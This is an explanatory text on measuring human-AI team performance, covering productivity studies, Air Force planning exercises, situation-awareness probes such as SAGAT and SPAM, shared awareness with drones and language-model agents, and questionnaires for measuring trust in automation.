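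Surveys avoid the problem but rely again on people's unreliable judgments. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how AI affected their work. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of the increase in the *value* they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. These estimates can both be right, because some of the work AI speeds up may add little value. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a data display in an hour that would have taken days, even though the project hardly needed it. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

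The 2025 trial had only 16 participants, too few to justify subtracting 40 points from everyone's estimate, and the 19 per cent slowdown it found should not be quoted as the effect of current AI. In July 2026, Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 was examined by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. On standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. The 2025 trial still shows that competent people can be wrong even about whether a machine is speeding them up or slowing them down. A rescue operator's remark that the detector "saves a lot of time" is therefore useful evidence of the operator's opinion, but testers still need to time the work.

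### The DASH-3 exercise

The third experiment in the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series was held in Las Vegas in September 2025. In it, software tools generated *courses of action*, plans for problems such as attacking a distant target or moving aircraft to another base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own release, reports that the tools' recommendations were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods". The best tool produced plans that were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

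Despite the name of the series, these figures compare people alone with machines alone. Henley gives no score for people working with the tools, so a reader cannot calculate augmentation or synergy. The comparison also favors the machines, because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance instead of the best crew's score.

Henley does not name the people who judged whether a plan was viable, describe their criteria or say whether they knew which plans came from software. These details matter because an officer may prefer plans that look familiar or be impressed by neat formatting. Henley also omits the number of plans, so nobody outside the exercise can work out how certain the 97 per cent is. The reported speeds are slightly inconsistent too. Henley quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, as saying that the tools needed less than a minute, which would save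 about 95 per cent of the 19 minutes, not "up to 90%".

Ohlund described the conditions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of it. But the company behind the 97 per cent tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the guidance so that its software could process them. The machine-alone score therefore depended partly on human work done before the test began.

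The exercise does show that software can turn a well-prepared briefing into plausible plans far faster than stressed people working on unfamiliar problems. This is useful, but Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating plans is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Henley quotes a participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the operators something to build on. This is the best hint of how a team might perform. If people have to finish the plans, the comparison should include the time that takes.

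The previous exercise, DASH-2, came closer to a test of teaming. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, crews with AI competed against crews without it at matching weapons to targets. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. But a Space Force general who took part said that not all of the software's options were viable. Some paired an infrared-guided weapon with a target under cloud. The U.S. Department of War said the software was about as accurate as people and that two companies had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Officials said that 70 per cent of one tool's solutions were valid before a proposed fix. At that rate, someone would have to find and reject about 90 bad plans for each problem.

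The most recent exercise had a better design. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes software that assessed baseline runs first without the companies' tools and then with them, which is the comparison needed to measure augmentation. The Air Force's release contains no performance figures from the exercise. A trial that could also show synergy would add the tools' unedited plans for the same problems and mix all the plans together before judges scored them.

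### Whether to test AI alone or with people

Most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) test only the machine working alone, with a human score for comparison. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this should change because benchmarks steer what developers build. They think a field that rewards AI for beating people will produce AI that replaces them, and will neglect abilities that matter mainly when AI works with people, such as asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping a person learn.

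They propose a first trial in which participants work on real software problems under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and a person and an AI taking turns. The researchers would measure the quality and speed of the work, and how well people solve new problems unaided before and after the session. None of the study arms discussed so far would reveal whether the human member of a team that scores well today is gradually losing the skill to check the machine.

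Standalone tests are cheaper and faster than trials with people. Developers can run a benchmark on every new version of a model and repeat it exactly. A trial with people takes months, so the model may be obsolete by the time the results come out, and the trial is harder to repeat because participants differ in skill and motivation. In its survey report, METR lists low running costs and replicability among the strengths of benchmarks, but warns that they often overstate how well AI does in real use and favour tasks that are easy to score. Standalone tests are also necessary for systems that may have to act when nobody can correct them, such as self-driving cars.

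Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this and would keep standalone tests. They suggest three tiers of testing: cheap standalone tests to screen every model, tests with simulated users to improve how models collaborate, and trials with real people for systems close to deployment. They concede that simulated users probably underrepresent human biases, tiredness and emotion. Their remaining disagreement with defenders of current practice is mostly about incentives, where they have less evidence. It is reasonable to think that developers build what benchmarks reward, but nobody yet knows whether a team benchmark would produce better partners or only models that score well on it.

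They are right on the narrower question of measurement, because synergy cannot be measured unless someone also tests the machine alone. In the experiments with hotel reviews and bird photographs, the AI alone scored 73 per cent on both tasks, while the teams scored 69 per cent on the reviews and 90 per cent on the photographs. Nobody could have predicted that 21-point difference from the AI's score, but the score was needed to show that the team judging hotel reviews did worse than the AI alone.

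For the rescue service, the three tiers would mean running every new version of the detector on a fixed set of images and recruiting operators only for versions the service might use. Suppose a new version scores 90 per cent alone instead of 85. The operators' 83 per cent might then rise or fall. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which improving an AI's solo accuracy made it less valuable to the team, because people found it harder to predict when it would be wrong.

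## Measuring situation awareness and how much of it is shared

The rescue service's third claim was that operators who get the detector's advice know as much about the scene as those who search without it. Counting the survivors that operators find cannot test this claim, so testers usually stop the task and ask the operators what they know about the scene.

### A freeze-probe test, step by step

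The best-known technique is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The tester freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks the operators about the situation. Their answers are scored against *ground truth*, an independent record of what was actually happening. For the rescue service, this means running simulated searches in which the scene changes, because still images don't give operators developing events from which to predict what will happen next.

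The questions come from a *goal-directed task analysis*. As Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, describe it, analysts interview people who know the job. They list the operator's goals, the decisions that each goal requires, and the information that each decision requires. They then sort this information into the three levels of awareness. Suppose one of the operator's goals is to get the rescue crew to a survivor safely, which means deciding which entrance the crew should use:

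| Level | What the operator needs to know | Question during the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Where the survivor is | In which of these six sectors is the survivor? |
| Understanding | Which routes the damaged wall threatens | Which entrance leads past the damaged wall? |
| Projection | Which routes will stay open | Which entrance will the crew still be able to use in ten minutes? |

This analysis takes a lot of time, but without it testers tend to ask whatever is easy to score. They might ask for the drone's exact altitude, which the operator may have no reason to know.

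*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 earlier reviews, recommends that participants first complete three to five training trials. The tester should let each scenario run for three minutes, then freeze it at least two or three times, at random moments three to six minutes apart. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions. The timing is random because people who know a freeze is coming can memorise the screen.

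The perception questions are simple to score because the simulator records where everything is. For the understanding questions, experts who can see the whole scenario agree on the right answers. For the projection questions, the testers can run the scenario forward and see which entrance stays open.

The review advises against adding the scores for the levels together. Suppose operators without the detector's advice correctly answer 70 per cent of both the perception and the projection questions, while operators with the advice correctly answer 90 per cent of the perception questions and 50 per cent of the projection questions. Both groups average 70 per cent, so a combined score would show no difference between them, even though the advice helps people see what is there and makes them worse at foreseeing what will happen.

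### Memory, interruption and guessing

One objection is that blanking the displays turns the exercise into a memory test. An operator who cannot recall the survivor's sector may know where to find it on the map, and that may be all the job requires. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, a review of 243 studies, Endsley (2021) replies that people with better working memory did not get better SAGAT scores. This shows that SAGAT scores do not simply measure memory, but not that an operator who would have looked the answer up is less aware than one who remembers it.

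Another objection is that the interruption changes the situation awareness the tester wants to measure. An operator who is asked about a damaged wall may infer that walls matter and watch them more closely from then on. Endsley found 11 studies that checked whether SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload, and none found that it did. But attention could shift without affecting performance. Testers can look for such a shift by comparing answers at the first freeze, before any question has drawn attention to the walls, with answers at later ones.

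People can also guess. If each question has *k* equally likely answers, testers can estimate the share that people really knew with the formula:

share known = (share correct − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

A score of 70 per cent on yes-or-no questions then means that the person knew only 40 per cent of the answers, because someone who knew nothing would score 50 per cent by guessing. With four possible answers, the same score means that they knew 60 per cent. People rarely guess blindly, although the formula assumes they do. An operator who never noticed a damaged wall can still work out that a collapsed building probably has one. Testers should therefore include questions with unexpected correct answers, such as whether there is an obstacle when there isn't one.

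### Asking without stopping, and asking afterwards

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators without freezing the task. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready, and the displays stay on. The tester records whether the answer is correct and how long it took. An operator who knows the answer replies at once, one who knows where to look takes a little longer, and one who has lost track has to search. SPAM therefore treats knowing where to find information as a form of awareness.

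However, an operator can also be slow to answer because they are busy, not just because their awareness is poor. Operators can put off a question until a quiet moment, so the test may miss the moments when their awareness is worst. SPAM is also not clearly less disruptive than freezing the task. In Endsley's comparison, SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that tested for these effects.

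Endsley also compared how often each technique detected a difference in awareness that researchers had expected, such as one between novices and experts. SPAM did so in 64 per cent of studies, and SAGAT in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies and 94 per cent of those that followed the recommended procedure. These figures favour SAGAT, but Endsley invented it. Expected differences also do not always exist, and a technique that detects none in those cases is working properly. For a simulated search, SAGAT still looks like the better choice, mainly because so many research teams have used it successfully.

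The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much cheaper. After the mission, operators rate how well they understood the situation, how much of their attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give. The score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose an operator watching a dangerous wall rates understanding at 6, demand at 5 and supply at 4, for a score of 5. Another operator has not noticed the wall, so the search seems easy. This operator gives the same ratings for understanding and supply but rates demand at only 2, for a score of 8. The less aware operator scores higher because people cannot report what they have failed to notice.

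In most studies that compared them, SART scores did not correlate significantly with probe results. Self-ratings measure how aware people feel, and the mission's outcome can influence the ratings. They are still worth collecting alongside probes. An operator who misreads the situation will probably check if unsure, but will probably send the crew in if confident. Testers can identify the dangerous cases by asking for a confidence rating with each answer.

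### How closely awareness tracks performance

Researchers disagree about how strongly awareness scores correlate with performance. Endsley reported average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so.

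A reanalysis covered all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the 46 papers. Endsley's filter excluded about half of them. The average correlation across all measures was 0.46 with the filter and 0.29 without it. Such a filter is bound to inflate the average when studies are small. The median study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be even nearly significant, so the filter excludes weaker ones.

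This criticism is convincing, and later work supports the lower figure. A larger meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) covered 678 correlations from 77 papers and found an average of 0.26, which means that awareness scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). Individual correlations could plausibly lie between −0.15 and 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive relationship.

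Bakdash takes the weak link between awareness and performance as a reason to consider revising the main theories of situation awareness. The weak link may also reflect how trials work. Knowing that a wall is unstable improves the result only if the wall falls, and in most trials it doesn't. Either way, testers cannot substitute an awareness score for a performance score, or assume that a display that improves awareness will also improve results.

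### A search with a robot dog

An experiment from September 2026 used freeze probes in a task much like the rescue operator's. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, compared two ways of keeping a person informed about a robot. One was a pair of augmented-reality glasses, which draw graphics over the wearer's view of the world. The other was a map on a phone with equivalent information. ("HRC" stands for human-robot collaboration.)

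Thirty people took part, 15 with each display. A four-legged robot went ahead through a room cluttered with tables, chairs and boxes to find places that needed attention. The participants followed and solved a word puzzle at each place. The researchers interrupted them three times as they walked. Everyone, including the phone users, wore the headset so that the researchers could white out their view and track their eyes.

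At each freeze, participants answered six questions, one at each level of awareness about the robot and one at each level about the surroundings. Just before the first freeze, a remote-control car appeared from behind a table and crossed the participant's path. Participants had to say which way the car was moving, whether it was heading for their path, and whether it would cross ahead of them or behind. They also had to say where the robot was, whether it was getting closer, and whether it could hit them if they stood still. A researcher steered the robot along a fixed route, so the correct answers were the same for everyone.

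The glasses helped people perceive the robot. At the first freeze, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where it was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The glasses did not help people understand or predict the robot's movements, and made no significant difference on any of the nine questions about the surroundings.

The eye-tracking data may explain this result, because both groups looked at the room itself for about 30 per cent of the time. People with glasses spent less of their viewing time on the map than people with phones (35 per cent, against 65), but they spent another 28 per cent on the graphics drawn over the room. Even so, they were slightly more confident that they would notice unexpected changes (3.0 out of 5, against 2.5). That difference could be due to chance, but a tester who relied on self-ratings might have credited the glasses with an improvement that the probes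 did not show.

The result for the robot's position is modest evidence because it comes from 30 people and was the only significant difference among the three questions about perceiving the robot. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the second freeze was too easy and that people could hear the robot nearby at the third. The wording of the questions also gave away an answer. One question was whether another person was entering the area, and the next was what that person was doing. Testers can avoid this by showing one question at a time and not letting people go back.

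Testers cannot pause a real rescue. For military field tests, Green and colleagues suggest setting aside less than a day of the exercise for a more controlled mission that testers can pause. They also propose using the reports soldiers already send. Commanders list the facts they most need, and testers could measure what share of these facts the soldiers report, how many reports are correct and how long they take. A rescue service could do the same with an operator's radio messages. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated this method. It would also miss anything an operator knew but did not report.

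### Scoring what the operator and the drone both know

All of these methods measure one person's awareness. *Shared situation awareness* is the extent to which team members have the same correct understanding of the things they both need to know. Testers can identify those things by doing a task analysis for each member and keeping the items that appear in both. Only the operator needs to know when the rescue crew will arrive, and only the drone needs the wind speed, which it uses to steer. Both need the survivor's location, the areas already searched, the no-fly zones and the time when the drone must return to charge. Testers who asked about anything else would penalise the team for dividing its work sensibly.

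Suppose the testers ask ten questions about these shared facts and get the following invented results:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Operator and drone both right | 6 |
| Only the operator right | 1 |
| Only the drone right | 2 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 1 |

The testers can calculate three scores from this table:

- **Agreement** is 7 out of 10, because the operator and the drone gave the same answer to the six questions they both got right and the one they both got wrong.
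- **Shared correct awareness** is 6 out of 10.
- **Something at least one member knows** is 9 out of 10 (6 + 1 + 2).

Agreement is the easiest to measure because it doesn't require ground truth, but it can mislead, since a team could agree on all ten questions and be wrong on every one. Suppose that on the last question both the operator and the drone had recorded the stairwell as searched when nobody had looked there. This would raise the agreement score, yet it would be the most dangerous of the ten results. Comparing answers can reveal a mistake when they differ, but when both make the same mistake, neither has a reason to go back to the stairwell.

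The gap between 6 and 9 is how much the team could gain by communicating better, since on three questions one member had a correct answer that the other lacked. Better communication would not have helped with the stairwell, which needed a new source of information.

The operator and the drone could score 6 without sharing any information. The operator was right on 7 questions and the drone on 8, so if their answers were unrelated, they would both be right on an average of 5.6 questions out of ten (0.7 × 0.8 × 10). Ten questions are also too few for a firm conclusion. If the questions are independent, 6 correct out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. To show that information was shared, the testers would need many more freezes and a comparison with teams whose members cannot communicate.

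### Reading the machine's answers

Testers take the drone's answers from its *world model*, the record its software keeps of where things are and of the drone's planned actions. They save a copy at the moment of the freeze and look up each fact. If the model places the survivor in sector 4, they record that as the drone's answer to the first question in the task analysis.

The testers need to set some scoring rules before the trial. They have to decide how far a recorded position can be from the true one and still count as right, and they should allow the operator the same margin. If the drone attaches a probability to each detection, they also have to decide how high it must be to count as an answer. A drone that gives a 55 per cent chance of a survivor in sector 4 would be right under one threshold and have no answer under another. A missing entry should count as "no answer" rather than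 wrong, because having no record of the stairwell is different from wrongly marking it as searched.

The log must also show which information the drone's software uses. If the drone stores a camera image of a cracked wall but its route planner never uses the image, the drone is not aware of the crack in any useful sense.

An agent built on a language model may have no such record. Its picture of the situation is spread across the text it has received and millions of internal numbers that testers cannot easily interpret. Testers can still save the agent's full input at the freeze, give it to a copy of the agent, and ask the copy the same questions they ask the operator. Using a copy keeps the questions from affecting the rest of the mission. Turning off the copy's access to sensors and search tools is equivalent to blanking the operator's displays.

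The copy's answers are weaker evidence than a world model, because a question may prompt the agent to work out something it was not using when the freeze began, just as a question about walls can prompt a person. Testers should repeat each question in different words and compare the answers with the agent's actions. If the copy says the east wing is closed but the original has just planned a route through it, the answer should not count as awareness. If testers can neither read the agent's state nor run a copy, they should report its awareness as unmeasured and give no shared score.

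Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that AI agents challenge the idea of shared awareness. The idea assumes that once team members see the situation the same way, updating each other will keep them coordinated. But an agent can change its plan halfway through a task and write fluent explanations with little evidence behind them. It can also behave differently from one session to the next because its developer has updated the model or it has stored new memories. A good score at one freeze may therefore be a poor predictor of the score at the next.

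They propose logging what the agent pays attention to, what it infers that the person wants and which futures it is considering. Testers could then measure *projection congruence*, the degree to which the person and the agent expect similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. For example, an operator and a drone may both know that there is a survivor in sector 4 and that the battery is at 20 per cent, and may answer every other question about the present correctly too. But the operator expects the drone to stay and light the scene, while the drone is about to leave and look for other survivors.

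Lou and colleagues argue from theory and report no experiment, so it remains unclear how quickly shared awareness breaks down in practice. Human teammates also change their plans, and freeze probes have always measured awareness only at single moments. Still, the argument gives testers good reasons to repeat the probes throughout a mission, ask about plans as well as facts, and start again when the model changes. The proposed logs might not be reliable, because an agent's account of what it is considering may be fluent but inaccurate.

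### Awareness as a coordinated response

A rival school of researchers looks for a team's awareness in how its members coordinate, rather than in what each member knows. Gorman, Cooke and Winner take this approach in *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, which considers teams where dozens or even thousands of people work from different information. No single person could know everything, and making everyone know the same things would waste their time. On this view, a team is aware of a critical change if the right members notice it, tell those who need to know and adjust what they do together.

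Testers can measure this by staging a disruption. Suppose that, 12 minutes into a simulated search, the fire service closes the airspace over the east wing and tells only the operator. The testers record when the operator acknowledges the message, when the drone receives the new limit, when it changes its route and whether it stays out of the closed area. If the operator acknowledges the closure after 5 seconds but never passes it on, a freeze probe would show that the operator knows about it. The staged disruption would show that the team failed to respond, because the drone would still fly into the closed airspace.

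This method is useful for teams with language-model agents because it doesn't depend on reading the agent's internal state. But a poor response can have causes other than poor awareness. The operator may know about the closure but lack the authority to redirect the drone, or may send the instruction and find that the software doesn't act on it. A team can also avoid the closed area by luck if the drone was already leaving. Probes help to separate these explanations. Testers can use both methods, preferably in separate runs, since freezing the task during a disruption would give the team time to think.

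### The synthetic-teammate experiments

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and their colleagues in Arizona applied this approach to teams with a machine member. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) is the final report of a project that began in 2011. In a laboratory simulation, a ground crew of three flew a drone to photograph targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled the aircraft and a photographer took the pictures. They communicated by text message, and each needed information from the others to do their job.

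In some crews the pilot was a "synthetic teammate". Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2016), in *The Synthetic Teammate as a Team Player in Command-and-Control Teams*, describe it as a computational cognitive model, a program that imitates the steps of human thinking. It predates today's language models. The National Academies drew on this line of research when they described the program's restricted English and its failure to anticipate its teammates' needs.

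*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of crew, ten of each, in which the pilot was the synthetic teammate, an inexperienced human participant or an experienced member of the research staff. The staff pilot was a useful benchmark because comparing the machine with novices could show only whether it was as good as a beginner. The researchers measured the crews' overall performance, how efficiently they dealt with each target, what they said to each other and how well they handled staged surprises.

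Crews with the synthetic pilot performed as well overall as crews with a novice human pilot, but they processed targets less efficiently. Crews with an experienced pilot did better than both. A tester who looked only at the overall mission score would have missed the inefficiency at each target and concluded that the synthetic pilot could adequately replace a novice.

Crew members can *push* information, which means offering it before anyone asks, or *pull* it, which means asking for it. For example, a navigator pushes by sending the altitude limit before the pilot needs it, and a photographer pulls by asking the pilot for the current altitude. *Team situation awareness within the context of human-autonomy teaming* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2017) found that crews that pushed more information had better team awareness and performed better. Crews with a synthetic pilot pushed and pulled less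 than all-human crews.

This pattern fits the idea that a good teammate anticipates what others need, but it does not prove that pushing information causes success, because a crew that is already doing well has more time to send helpful messages. To test the cause, researchers would have to vary only how much information the machine offers.

People may also behave differently when they believe a teammate is a machine. Demir, McNeese and Cooke examined this in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* by telling some participants that their pilot was synthetic and others that the pilot was a human in another location. When testers compare a real machine with a real person, part of any difference may come from what participants believe about their teammate.

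*Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, by Grimm and colleagues, examines whether a crew changes the way it works when conditions change, which message counts do not show. It uses *entropy*, a measure of how varied and unpredictable a system's behaviour is. Low entropy means that the crew is keeping to a stable pattern, and high entropy means that it is reorganising. Neither is good in itself. A burst of high entropy after a failure could mean that the crew is adapting or that it is confused, so testers also need to know whether it overcame the problem.

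Disruptions can reveal differences between teams that don't appear in routine work. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues studied crews in which a researcher secretly played the part of the AI, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". When conditions got worse, pairs of humans volunteered more information to each other and their trust rose. In pairs of a human and the supposed AI, trust fell and people volunteered less information to the machine, just when the crew most needed it.

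## Measuring trust with questionnaires and other indicators

Researchers usually give people questionnaires to detect changes in trust like the one in the Wizard of Oz experiment. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a count of 30 published questionnaires on trust in technology, along with many single questions that researchers wrote for their own studies.

### What a trust scale has to show

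A trust scale is a set of statements, such as "The system is reliable", that people rate, often from 1 to 7. Before using one, testers should look for evidence of four things.

*Reliability* means that the scale gives consistent results. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer all the statements in a similar way. If there are *k* statements and the average correlation between pairs of them is *r*, then (for statements with a similar spread of answers):

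alpha = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With 12 statements and an average correlation of 0.55, alpha is 0.94, which is very high. But alpha rises with the number of statements, so a long scale can have a high alpha even if it measures two different things.

*Factor structure* describes which statements in a questionnaire have correlated answers. Suppose people who call a system dependable nearly always call it reliable too, but both answers are only weakly correlated with whether they call it deceptive. The scale then has two factors, and a single total score may hide a difference between them.

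*Sensitivity* means that scores change when the machine changes. If testers cut the detector's accuracy from 85 to 60 per cent and the operators see enough of its mistakes, their trust scores should fall.

The last requirement is a *link to behaviour*. People with higher scores should generally rely on the machine more, although the link need not be strong, because rules and time pressure also affect reliance. A scale with no such link may still describe what people believe, but testers cannot use it to predict how much people will rely on the machine.

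### The 12-statement scale that most researchers use

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust scale in 2000. Seven of its statements express trust ("The system is dependable") and five express distrust ("The system is deceptive"). Testers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and combine all 12 ratings into one score.

The scale became popular before anyone had tested it properly. Its creators asked people how closely words related to trust or distrust, grouped the words, and turned them into statements. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), a review from George Mason University, scores this work 6 out of 13. The original paper did not define trust or report the scale's reliability or validity, and it is unclear whether the researchers tested the finished statements.

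Later studies supplied some of the missing evidence. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports two experiments with 270 people each. Participants read a short story about an AI application, such as a self-driving car. The AI performed well or badly in the first experiment and showed high or low integrity in the second. Trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better version, and alpha was 0.94. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the AI. This is good evidence of sensitivity, but the participants only read about a machine and said what they would do, and an operator who has spent an hour checking real alerts may answer differently.

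In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) examined whether the scale measures one thing or two. They combined 503 completed questionnaires from six US Army studies with fewer than 100 participants in total. The correlations they report average 0.76 between trust statements, 0.64 between distrust statements, and only 0.41 between a trust statement and a distrust statement. Alpha for all 12 statements would still be about 0.94, so a high alpha does not show that a scale measures a single thing.

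Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers should consider trust and distrust separately. Their statistical case for two factors is reasonable, but their evidence that two scores are more informative than one is weaker. Twenty people worked with target-recognition software under four arrangements. Average trust was lower (4.50 against 5.16) and average distrust was higher (2.55 against 2.14) when participants had to fill in gaps in the software's reasoning themselves than when the software filled them. Wright and colleagues treat this opposite movement as a reason to keep the scores separate, but one would expect the same result if distrust were simply the opposite of trust.

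The two factors could also come from the wording, since people may answer negative statements differently whatever the topic. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two factors and could not rule out this explanation. Testers can use the scale without settling the question. Reporting both scores takes no extra effort, and readers can still combine them.

The scale may also make people look more trusting than they are. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that it skews answers towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The strong wording of some distrust statements may contribute, since few operators would call a survivor detector "underhanded", even if they thought it was poor. If an operator gives all five distrust statements a 1 and all seven trust statements a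 neutral 4, the average after reversing the distrust scores is 5.25 out of 7, which looks like moderate trust. The five distrust statements also come first, so testers could shuffle the order for half of the operators to see whether it affects the ratings.

A constant bias does little harm when testers compare two versions of a detector, because it raises both scores by the same amount, but it matters a great deal when they set a pass mark such as "average trust above 5".

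Researchers often adapt the scale, for example by replacing "the system" with "the robot" or leaving out statements that do not seem to fit. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily invalidate a validated scale. Aeschbach, von Felten and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern that AI researchers often borrow questionnaires from other fields without validating them for AI. Testers who change a scale should report exactly what they changed and recheck the scale's reliability.

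### Scales for understanding, robots and moral trust

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, has nine statements, four about understanding ("I understand the system's limitations") and five about performance ("The system helps me achieve my goals"). Its developers first validated it with military-affiliated and civilian participants.

Testers should report the two parts of TOAST separately, because operators with very different views can get the same overall score. Suppose one operator rates the understanding statements at 7 and the performance statements at 2, and another rates them at 2 and 6. Both average 4.2, but the first feels sure of how the detector works and thinks it performs poorly, while the second likes it without feeling they understand it. The understanding score shows only how well people think they understand the machine. To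 find out whether they do, testers would have to ask them in which situations it fails.

In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) tested TOAST with 294 people recruited online. Participants sorted bullets from empty casings and could leave the decision to an automated "Helper" that was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. In the first stage, they decided whether to use Helper for each item. In the second, they decided for four items at a time, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for errors. They completed TOAST before the task and after each stage.

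After the first stage, TOAST scores had fallen among people with the poor Helper and had not changed significantly among people with the good one, so TOAST was sensitive to the difference. After the second stage, scores fell by similar amounts in both groups, although Helper was as accurate as before. People may have worried about the high penalties or disliked being unable to step in on single items. Testers therefore cannot assume that a lower score means the machine got worse.

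The final scores did not correlate with reliance (−0.03), and with a sample this large the true correlation is unlikely to be above 0.1. Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how sharply people switched to manual sorting as the penalty rose, so someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would score the same. The experiment therefore shows that TOAST did not predict how people responded to a higher penalty, but TOAST could still be related to how often people use a machine. Porter and Fealing still recommend TOAST for predicting how well users will accept new systems, but this experiment does little to support that use.

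Kristin Schaefer's 2016 scale of trust in robots has 40 items and a 14-item short form. People estimate the percentage of the time a robot will behave in a certain way, such as acting consistently. Testers can compare this estimate with the robot's record, which they cannot do with a rating of 5 out of 7. For example, an operator expects too much of a drone if they estimate that it will act consistently 95 per cent of the time and its log shows that it does so 85 per cent of the time.

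All these scales are mainly about whether the machine works. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's 16-item multidimensional scale (2021) also covers moral trust, such as whether a robot is sincere and ethical. Moral trust matters most when a machine makes choices that affect people, such as whether a drone continues its search or stays with an injured person. Some of the scale's words may make little sense for software that only marks survivors in images. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, cite research in which people defined the words in trust questionnaires differently and found some questions ambiguous. They suggest defining the terms beforehand.

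| Scale | Items | What people rate | Possible use in a drone trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | 12 | Trust and distrust | Before and after a session |
| TOAST | 9 | Their own understanding and the machine's performance | After training, to find operators who feel unsure of the detector's limits |
| Schaefer | 40 or 14 | How often a robot will do what it should | Comparing expectations with the drone's record |
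| Malle and Ullman | 16 | Performance and moral qualities | When the drone makes choices that affect people |

A trust questionnaire written for a particular job is not necessarily better than a general one. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) thought that general questionnaires missed what matters to soldiers in battle, so they wrote their own with help from experienced soldiers. It included questions about whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a human "battle buddy". In answers from three of their six events, they found four factors, one of which made little sense. They concluded that this version might not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

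Scales written for human colleagues or for simple automation may also fail to measure what is distinctive about human-machine teams. For example, no statement in TOAST covers whether the machine offers information without being asked. If a drone stopped telling the operator where it was going next, it would be a worse teammate, but its TOAST score might hardly change. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) addresses this concern by examining whether existing measures are sensitive enough for such teams. Anyone who uses its results should also read the *Corrigendum* (2025) in the same volume.

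### When to ask, and about whom

A questionnaire before the mission records what people expect, and one afterwards records what they remember, which the outcome may have influenced. Neither shows how trust changed in between. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) reports two experiments on automated driving in which trust rose during the first interactions, dipped after a malfunction and then recovered. Questionnaires given only at the beginning and end would have missed the dip. Trust did not dip among people who had more information about how the system worked.

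The Jian scale's twelve statements are too many to answer every few minutes, so *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* introduces a three-statement version, about whether people are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. The short version distinguished good from bad AI in two more experiments with about 180 people each. Its alpha of 0.97 implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between the three statements, so people answer them almost as if they were the same question. This suggests a single question might do nearly as well for frequent measurement.

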